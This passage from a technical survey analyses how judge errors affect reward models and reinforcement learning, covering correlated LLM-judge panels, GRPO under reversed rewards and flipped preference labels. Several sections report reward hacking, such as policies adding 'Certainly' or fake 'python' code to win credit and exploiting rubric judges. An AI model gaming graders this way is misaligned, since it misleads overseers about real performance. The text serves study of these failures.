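Refreshing therefore adds βd ln m. The second reward model adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same for each new reward model. Refreshing does not reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from independent noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds, using a small policy of 410 million parameters and a much larger gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, with various ways of combining old and new data. The gains levelled off after three rounds, roughly as the formula suggests, and a little over-optimisation remained in every design.

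The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth, despite the new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the outputs losing variety after so much training. Starting from a blend of earlier versions of the policy steadily improved the average result, but the worst runs still did badly. A developer who doesn't want to start over each round therefore has to stop each round early.

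In these experiments the new labels were correct by definition, because the gold model supplied them. In practice, labels come from people or another model. If those labelers also mistake the rare wrong answers for correct ones, the refreshed judge will learn to accept those answers too.

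## Whether adding judges cancels their errors

A panel of judges can outvote a persistent error only if most of its members don't make it, so how much adding judges helps depends on how much their errors overlap.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and effective votes

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions. An odd number of voters choose between two options, they choose independently, and each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The chance that a majority of k voters is right is then the sum of

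C(k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(k − i)

over every i greater than k/2, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i voters out of k. For nine judges who are each 70% accurate, the sum is 90%. It approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, it approaches zero instead.

Of the theorem's assumptions, independence is the most likely to fail. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on two thirds of programs, but only 30% of the time on the other third, which contain subtle faults. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of nine is right on 99.9% of the easy programs but only 10% of the difficult ones, where adding judges makes the majority less accurate. Overall, the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

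The overlap makes the judges' errors correlated. The probability that two of these judges are both right is 0.57 (2/3 × 0.81 + 1/3 × 0.09), compared with 0.49 if they were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p), which is 0.21, gives a correlation c of 0.38.

To convert c into effective votes, score each judge 1 when right and 0 when wrong, so that each score has a variance of v = p(1 − p). The average of k scores has a variance of

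(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)c)

while the average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

This n is the panel's number of effective votes. It can't exceed 1/c, however many judges the developer adds. For the judges in the example:

| Judges | Effective votes | Majority is right, if errors were independent | Majority is right, with the shared errors |
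|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 78% | 72% |
| 9 | 2.2 | 90% | 70% |
| No limit | 2.6 | 100% | 67% |

The number of effective votes doesn't fully determine the majority's accuracy. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that even with three judges, the correlations between pairs don't determine it. If difficulty varied smoothly from item to item instead of falling into two groups, nine judges that are each 70% accurate, with the same correlation, would reach about 74%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this smoother model on repeated votes from single judges. On two benchmarks, the model's median error was under one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 8 to 9 points.

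### Nine models with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main test used 1,000 items from MNLI, a language-inference dataset in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

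The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would supply at most about 2.6 effective votes. The first five judges supplied 1.96 on average, so the last four added only 0.22.

To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli simulated votes with each judge's own pattern of mistakes at three levels of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 90% above, even though the judges averaged only 67.5%, because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli repeated the test on two other inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers:

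| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the MNLI count between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because the average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

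Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) suggests treating a lack of disagreement as a possible sign of dependence. Nine independent judges with 70% accuracy would be unanimous on only 4% of items, compared with 32% here. A developer can see high agreement without knowing any correct answers, but easy questions also produce it, so the developer needs to distinguish easy questions from dependent judges.

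Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable disagreement with the human majority. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The number of effective votes was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

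Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without correct labels. Another weights each judge by its measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

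Part of the panel's shortfall on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench comes from weaker judges outvoting a stronger one. On SNLI, relying on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone would close 46% of the gap, and relying on the best judge would close 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying the best judge requires correct labels, but so does weighting votes by accuracy. Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and not in how their votes are combined is therefore too strong, because giving one judge all the weight is also a way of combining votes.

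### What the votes are counted for

Using more and newer models did not raise the number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three inference datasets. They scored each label as right or wrong and found that the 32 models together provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three datasets.

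The count changes if a developer wants the panel to reproduce the share of people who choose each label, such as 60%, 30% and 10%. It then matters which of the minority labels a judge picks. Li and colleagues measured the squared distance between the panel's shares and people's shares. On MNLI, the label of one randomly chosen person has an average squared error of 0.454, and the pooled labels of m people have an error of 0.454/m. The panel's error was 0.197, so it was as accurate as the pooled labels of 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, people. On the other two datasets, it was equivalent to 3.8 and 3.4 people. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add at most about 0.1 to the count.

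A third count measures how varied the judges' departures from people's labels are. By this count, the panel is equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. It doesn't measure how large the departures are or whether they cancel when averaged. Li and colleagues constructed a four-judge panel whose diversity rose by 14% while its error rose by 25%. The count of about two is the relevant one for a judge that accepts or rejects outputs.

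Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five and seven by starting with the most accurate individual judges and replacing one or two of them. In all eight cases, which included a dataset of toxic comments, some replacement raised both accuracy and diversity. The panels with the largest gains in diversity were 25% to 56% more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second, but the strong judges had been making many of the same mistakes.

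Adding judges could also lower a panel's score. On MNLI, a panel of the seven most accurate judges scored 1.1 points lower than a panel of the top five. Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same 1,000 items, so the small accuracy gains may be partly luck. The increase in diversity is probably too large to be luck.

### Better models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

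Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so it seems unlikely that most of the trend arises because accurate models fail only on hard questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

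Shared errors also distort a single judge's scores for other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between marks and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Excluding a model from judging its own answers doesn't solve this,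 because judges also favor similar models from other companies.

### Where panels help

Panels usually beat their average member, as Kohli's MNLI panel did by 4.5 points. A developer who has no correct labels can't tell which judge is best, so the average member is a fair comparison. The best judge may also change with the task, as *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found. On one task in that paper, a plain average of all judges did worse than the best single judge, while a weighted average did slightly better.

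A panel of small models can also match a large one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-4. The judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. On one dataset the panel's κ with human judgments was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, and the panel was also ahead on the other two. It beat each of its own members on two of the three datasets, though Kohli describes the result as a comparison with the average judge. However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task, and an instruction not to overthink raised its κ from 0.63 to 0.73.

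*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of judges can beat all its members even when it is worth only a few independent votes. Seven models, each with three prompts, checked facts about 12,726 products. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel scored 95.0%, while the individual models scored between about 76% and 93%. A smaller panel of three different models scored 91.8%, and one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

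The comparison is biased towards the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without review because the panel's majority agreed with them. An audit suggests that about 2% of the final labels are wrong, an error rate as large as the panel's lead over the best models. But the audit supports trusting unanimous verdicts on this task, since the reviewer checked 100 of them and overturned none.

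Giving judges different information may help more than changing the prompt. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at council meetings from three different sets of audio examples. The three versions were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been 94% accurate, so the panel achieved a small part of the possible gain.

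People share errors too. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and found between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models had. This comparison favors people, because the correct label was defined as the one most people chose. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake becomes the correct label, and a model that reads the sentence correctly is marked wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from language inference and multiple-choice questions, where each item has a few fixed options. The exceptions vary widely. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three models from different companies gave trading signals with an error correlation of 0.96, so together they had only 1.03 effective votes. Their majority vote was 59.9% accurate, compared with 64.9% for independent judges. In Li and colleagues' test on toxic comments, 32 judges had 1.7 effective votes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026),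 judges had to pick which of two answers containing advertising people preferred. A majority of eight judges scored 47.9%, and the best single judge scored 48.1%. A small model trained on human preferences reached 50.5%, so human labels helped more than extra judges did. Kohli cautions that judges may overlap more or less when they review code or long answers.

### Training against a panel

A panel can greatly reduce the average error rate and still leave errors that a policy can exploit. Suppose nine judges each accept 10% of bad answers. The same 2% of bad answers fool all nine, and the judges' other mistakes are independent. A majority vote cuts the false positive rate from 10% to just over 2%. If the developer is filtering a fixed batch of answers, the panel lets through about a fifth as many bad ones as a single judge would.

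In training, a policy can exploit the remaining 2% as it would a single judge's persistent errors, and adding more judges does not prevent this. The panel does protect against errors that only a minority of its members make. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is weakest when the policy resembles its judges, because the judges are then most likely to miss the mistakes the policy makes most readily.

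## Whether reinforcement learning survives the errors of real graders

Two papers from 2026 trained language models on faulty rewards and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that a model learning to program lost almost no performance when a fifth of its groups of answers received reversed rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, reports losses of 8 to 10 points in mathematics. Both findings can be right because the rewards contained different kinds of errors.

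### Errors redrawn on every visit

For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Andreas Plesner, Francisco Guzmán and Anish Athalye trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short Python problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. GRPO compared 16 programs at a time. In the main experiment, every time a problem came up, the team reversed all the test results for all 16 programs with probability p. They then scored the trained model with correct tests on 90 other problems, averaging two late evaluations over three to six runs per setting:

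| Groups reversed (p) | Late score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The intervals do not rule out a loss of almost 3 points at 20%, and they cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 problems. A smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per condition, gave 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed.

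The small losses make sense given how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose one program in a group of four passes every test and the others pass none. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for the good program and −0.58 for each bad one. Reversing the group makes the rewards 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages −1.73 and 0.58. The sign changes but the size doesn't. If A is the correct advantage, the average over many reversals is

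(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When p is 20%, the average update still points in the right direction, but at 60% of its normal size. This factor, 1 − 2p, is J, as it was for randomly flipped labels. The calculation leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the probability of an output. It also leaves out a fixed penalty for answers without a code block. The team never reversed that penalty, so even when p was 50%, the rewards carried some information about format.

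Redrawing the errors also gave the policy many chances to recover from them, since each problem came up about 33 times during training. If 20% of grades are reversed, the chance that most of a problem's grades are reversed is below 1 in 10,000. That chance rises to 0.8% at 30% and 12% at 40%, where the scores also fall clearly. These figures are only a rough guide, because learning isn't a majority vote.

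### Errors on single answers

The team also compared four ways of placing errors, each at a rate of 10%. The test results for a group form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. An error can reverse the whole grid, a column, a row or a single cell. These are the final scores:

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
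| One test, for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One program, on all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One program on one test | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these settings were run only once or twice, but in both models, errors on single programs did more harm than errors that affected the whole group. The average reward for a program is the same in all four cases, so the difference must come from the comparison within the group.

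If a judge reverses its verdicts on a whole group of 16 correct programs, all 16 still receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing. If it wrongly rejects only one, that program gets an advantage of nearly −4. With a 10% error rate on single programs, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one wrong rejection. The effects of these errors cancel on average, but they move the policy at random and increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. When 95% of programs are correct, the formula J/σ from *Rate or Fate?* gives an average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect programs of 4.6 with a perfect judge and 2.3 with 10% errors on single programs. Reversing 10% of whole groups would leave a gap of 3.7.

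Real judges make partly correlated errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model write eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and marked them with rule-based judges. The correlation between errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, so eight verdicts were equivalent to about 1.7 verdicts with independent errors. The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from problem difficulty, which Xin did not separate out.

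Shared errors of this kind usually don't reverse a group's advantages. If a judge can't read square roots, it rejects the right answers along with the wrong ones, and the model learns nothing from the group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye calculated the effect of wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances that each affect whole groups independently. At 20% for each, 64% of groups keep their correct advantages, 4% have them reversed and 32% have none. The average update is again 60% of its normal size, but it varies less.

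### Labels that are always wrong

Two papers from 2025 had made stronger claims about robustness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made of the model's own wrong answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, came within 5% of the score it reached when trained with the correct key. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, their Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards.

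Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' key and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several right answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the right answers to each problem, and used a program and GPT-5 to compare the supposed errors with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the data. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes in GPT-5's comparisons.

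Every label on the remaining 12,769 problems appeared to be wrong. The same model scored lower when trained on these labels than on clean ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems and 8.5 on AMC competition problems. Rewarding the model just for putting its final answer in a box worked as well as training on the wrong labels, or better. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

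Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, paired with the queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its examples and corrected 372, or 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected examples. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples.

The error rates in the two 2026 papers aren't on the same scale. Reversing the rewards in half of all groups reduces J to 0. If half of all questions have a wrong label, the judge still accepts right answers to the other half, so its TPR is about 0.5. If each wrong label also matches a third of the bad answers to its question, the FPR is 0.17 and J is 0.33, the same as if a third of all rewards were reversed. Zhu and Kang's model lost about 3 points on MATH-500 with half the labels wrong, and the programming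 model lost 2 with 30% of groups reversed. Given the different tasks, these results hardly conflict.

When every label is wrong, J is negative on every question, because the judge rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer. *Rate or Fate?* predicts collapse in this case. The policy did learn to give the wrong answers, which were originally its own mistakes, and received about 2.5 times the average reward it received with correct labels. Its accuracy on the benchmarks peaked after about 200 steps and then declined. On a single attempt it still beat the untrained model, probably because it had learned the required format. Given several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

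*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the policy can produce from those it can't. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though a label the policy never produces should only keep it from learning from that question. One possible reason is that an answer that matches a random label by chance is usually the only one rewarded in its group of 16, which gives it an advantage of nearly 4.

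### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also gave out rewards at random, and the score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Mislabelled data can't explain that gain, because the random rewards didn't depend on any label. J is 0 for random rewards, so the policy should only have drifted.

*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards contain no information. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the habit was reasoning in a code-like style. A second group suspects that the model had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards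 gave stable gains. A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gain and that strong models from other families also improve.

The survey leaves the question open, but the evidence of memorisation is strong enough that a gain on MATH-500 is a poor measure of how well this model tolerates a bad judge. Shao and colleagues' gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Robustness to reversed rewards also varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

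### Errors a policy can learn from

Zhu and Kang object that the random reversals in Lv and colleagues' experiment don't resemble a rule-based judge, which gives the same verdict each time it grades the same answer. The objection applies equally to *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, who acknowledge that their reversals don't model persistent blind spots.

Persistence alone doesn't determine the damage, however. It also matters whether the error depends on the answer, and whether the same trick works on many questions:

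| Error | Same on every visit? | Depends on the answer? | Works on many questions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of groups reversed | No | No | No | 0.6 points lost |
| All labels wrong | Yes | Yes | No | 9.8 points lost |
| Unit tests that miss faults | Yes | Yes | Policy found no such trick | Accuracy on new problems about the same |
| Credit for the word "python" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6% correct, against 85.6% |

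A wrong label rewards one answer to one question, and that answer has limited use elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* covers a study by Zhang, shown in the third row, in which unit tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points because they accepted faulty programs. Those acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

The last row comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and built chosen errors into an otherwise perfect judge. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning. A judge that rejected correct answers in a common format also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. When the judge accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models added the word and kept reasoning mostly correctly, but stopped improving at 64% because every answer earned full reward.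 When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and lost the ability to do the sums.

The extra reward an answer earned with the trigger, multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start, predicted these outcomes better than the initial FPR, which did not predict them. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the earlier calculation that a rare wrong answer takes over only if the judge accepts it more often than correct ones.

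### Corrections that assume known error rates

*Checking the Checkers* describes two corrections by Cai and colleagues that use known error rates to undo the average effect of random errors, as Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss does. The backward correction needs both the TPR and the FPR, while the forward correction needs only the rate at which the judge rejects good answers. A developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second model. The developer has to apply either correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

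Correcting for a judge's errors can help. When a judge rejected good answers in certain formats, a method called forward correction raised Cai and colleagues' score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real judges, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models from a labelled sample, and their correction raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, neither this correction nor four other variants of GRPO beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected examples.

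The correction fails because it uses only the verdict and an average error rate. It assigns one value to every accepted answer and another to every rejected one, so on a mislabelled question the wrong answer still scores higher than the right one. A correctly labelled question needs no correction, and an average error rate of 50% is accurate for neither question.

In the survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong labels. For wrongful rejections, a second judge can recheck the answers the first one rejects. TinyV, a small model that does this, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Learnable triggers are harder to fix. Egashira and colleagues found that when a perfect judge was consulted every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required consulting it every two steps.

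### Language models as judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye also replaced their unit tests with language models that read a program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter version, the best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, although this experiment included only one run per judge.

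The smaller judge's F1 score, which combines the share of real passes it recognises with the share of its predicted passes that are real, ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85. This is similar to the F1 of 0.77 to 0.85 that would result from randomly reversing 20% to 30% of test results if 70% of them were passes. Reversals at those rates lowered performance by one or two points when applied to whole groups at random, while using this judge lowered it by about 20.

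Many tasks have neither tests nor an answer key. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a model judge which criteria an answer meets. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models this way on medical, legal and financial questions. They compared 12 judges and used the same three frontier models to measure each judge's accuracy and to score the trained policies.

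The least accurate judge was also the worst for training, but accuracy did not reliably rank the others. Training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54 on difficult medical tasks, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 when it judged its own training, but the policy ended up below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues did not establish why, but one possible explanation is the bias toward similar models that Goel and colleagues found.

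Cheap judges often worked well. Using Gemma 4 26B throughout gave scores that were, on average, within 1 point of those from the best available judge, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models. Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results, so the gap may be larger on new tasks. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy gave scores within 2.7 points of the best judge's on average, but lost 6.2 points on the mixed medical tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that the choice of judge affects the trained policy even when the rubric is fixed. It uses several judges to set the reward and includes their disagreement in the signal.

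Model judges that score the final results may miss the same faults as the training judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore checked training judges against a panel of stronger models. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a weak judge of medical answers wrongly credited about 10% of criteria before training. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts. A more accurate judge can't compensate for important criteria missing from the rubric.

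## What wrong preference labels do to reward models and AI feedback

In reward modelling, a wrong preference label affects the policy only by changing the reward model's scores. How those scores change determines whether the policy learns more slowly or learns the wrong behaviour.

### From a flipped label to a score gap

The Bradley–Terry model (1952) converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Conversely, if people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, A's score minus B's is ln(p/(1 − p)).

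Suppose each label then flips with probability h. A label favors A if people prefer A and the label survives, or if they prefer B and the label flips. The share of labels that favor A is therefore

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* derives the same expression for graded rewards. If p is 0.8 and h is 0.25, the share is 0.65, and the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The same response is still preferred as long as h is below 1/2, because the share minus one half equals (1 − 2h)(p − 1/2).

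Flipped labels shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A 99% preference implies a gap of 4.6, which falls to 1.07 when a quarter of the labels are flipped (h = 0.25). At that rate, no gap can exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. This can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is 4 points better than C, B is 1.9 points better than D, and D is 1.9 points better than C. B is then 3.8 points better than C, so A is 0.2 points better than B. After the flips, A's lead over C shrinks to 1.05, but the two smaller gaps shrink only to 0.78 each, which puts B 1.55 points above C and half a point above A.

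*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward still ranks all answers in their true order despite label errors, the policy that maximizes that reward under a KL penalty is better than the starting model. It may still be worse than the policy that exact scores would produce.

### Errors that follow a feature

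Suppose a labeller judges four fifths of pairs on quality and picks the longer answer in the remaining fifth. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 60% of the time, so the reward model gives it a bonus of 0.41 points. More labels only make the estimate of this bonus more precise. A longer answer will outscore a better, shorter one if it would win more than 37.5% of comparisons judged on quality alone.

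If length is unrelated to quality, this bias changes only 10% of the labels, compared with 25% in the earlier example, but it reverses some direct preferences that random flips would only weaken. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an early form of AI feedback guided by written principles, in 2022. Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that AI labels produced policies about as good as human labels did. The AI labels were wrong on 22% of pairs of summaries. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published error rates for the MT-Bench benchmark, which were similar for human and AI labels: 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 15% to 34% for AI.

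However, a large group of people will make varied mistakes, while a single model has the same biases on every pair it labels. If the 22% were random flips, a developer could compensate with about 1/(1 − 0.44)², or 3.2, times as much data. If the errors came from a preference for long answers, more data would not help.

Persistent errors are also harder to find. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model. It flagged 39% and 48% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and SHP, but only 4% in a third human-labelled dataset. Cleanlab looks for labels that contradict a model's predictions, so it can miss a consistent error that the model has learned from the same labels. UltraFeedback once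 had a bug in its scores, and according to Wu (2026) in *Aligning to Illusions*, correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after release.

Another possible source of persistent error is an opinion in the labeller's prompt. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

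### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how flipped labels affect direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and dialogue, and treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They then measured the trained policy's win rate, which is how often it beat the starting model. Below a flip rate of 30%, a rise of ten percentage points in the flip rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model more than half the time when 45% of labels were flipped.

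The steep fall at the end matches the inverse-square rule, under which going from 10% to 20% flipped labels requires 1.8 times as much data, and going from 40% to 45% requires four times as much. Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried errors concentrated on close pairs and errors from noise in the scores, and found about the same harm at the same error rate. None of their three types of error favored a feature such as length, so the experiment can't support their broad conclusion that only the rate of errors matters, not the type.

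Discarding pairs with a small score gap removed more than half the data but still helped against both of these other types. It didn't help against uniform random flips. The gaps came from the same reward model that supplied the correct labels, and a developer wouldn't have that model. Stronger KL penalties generally didn't help.

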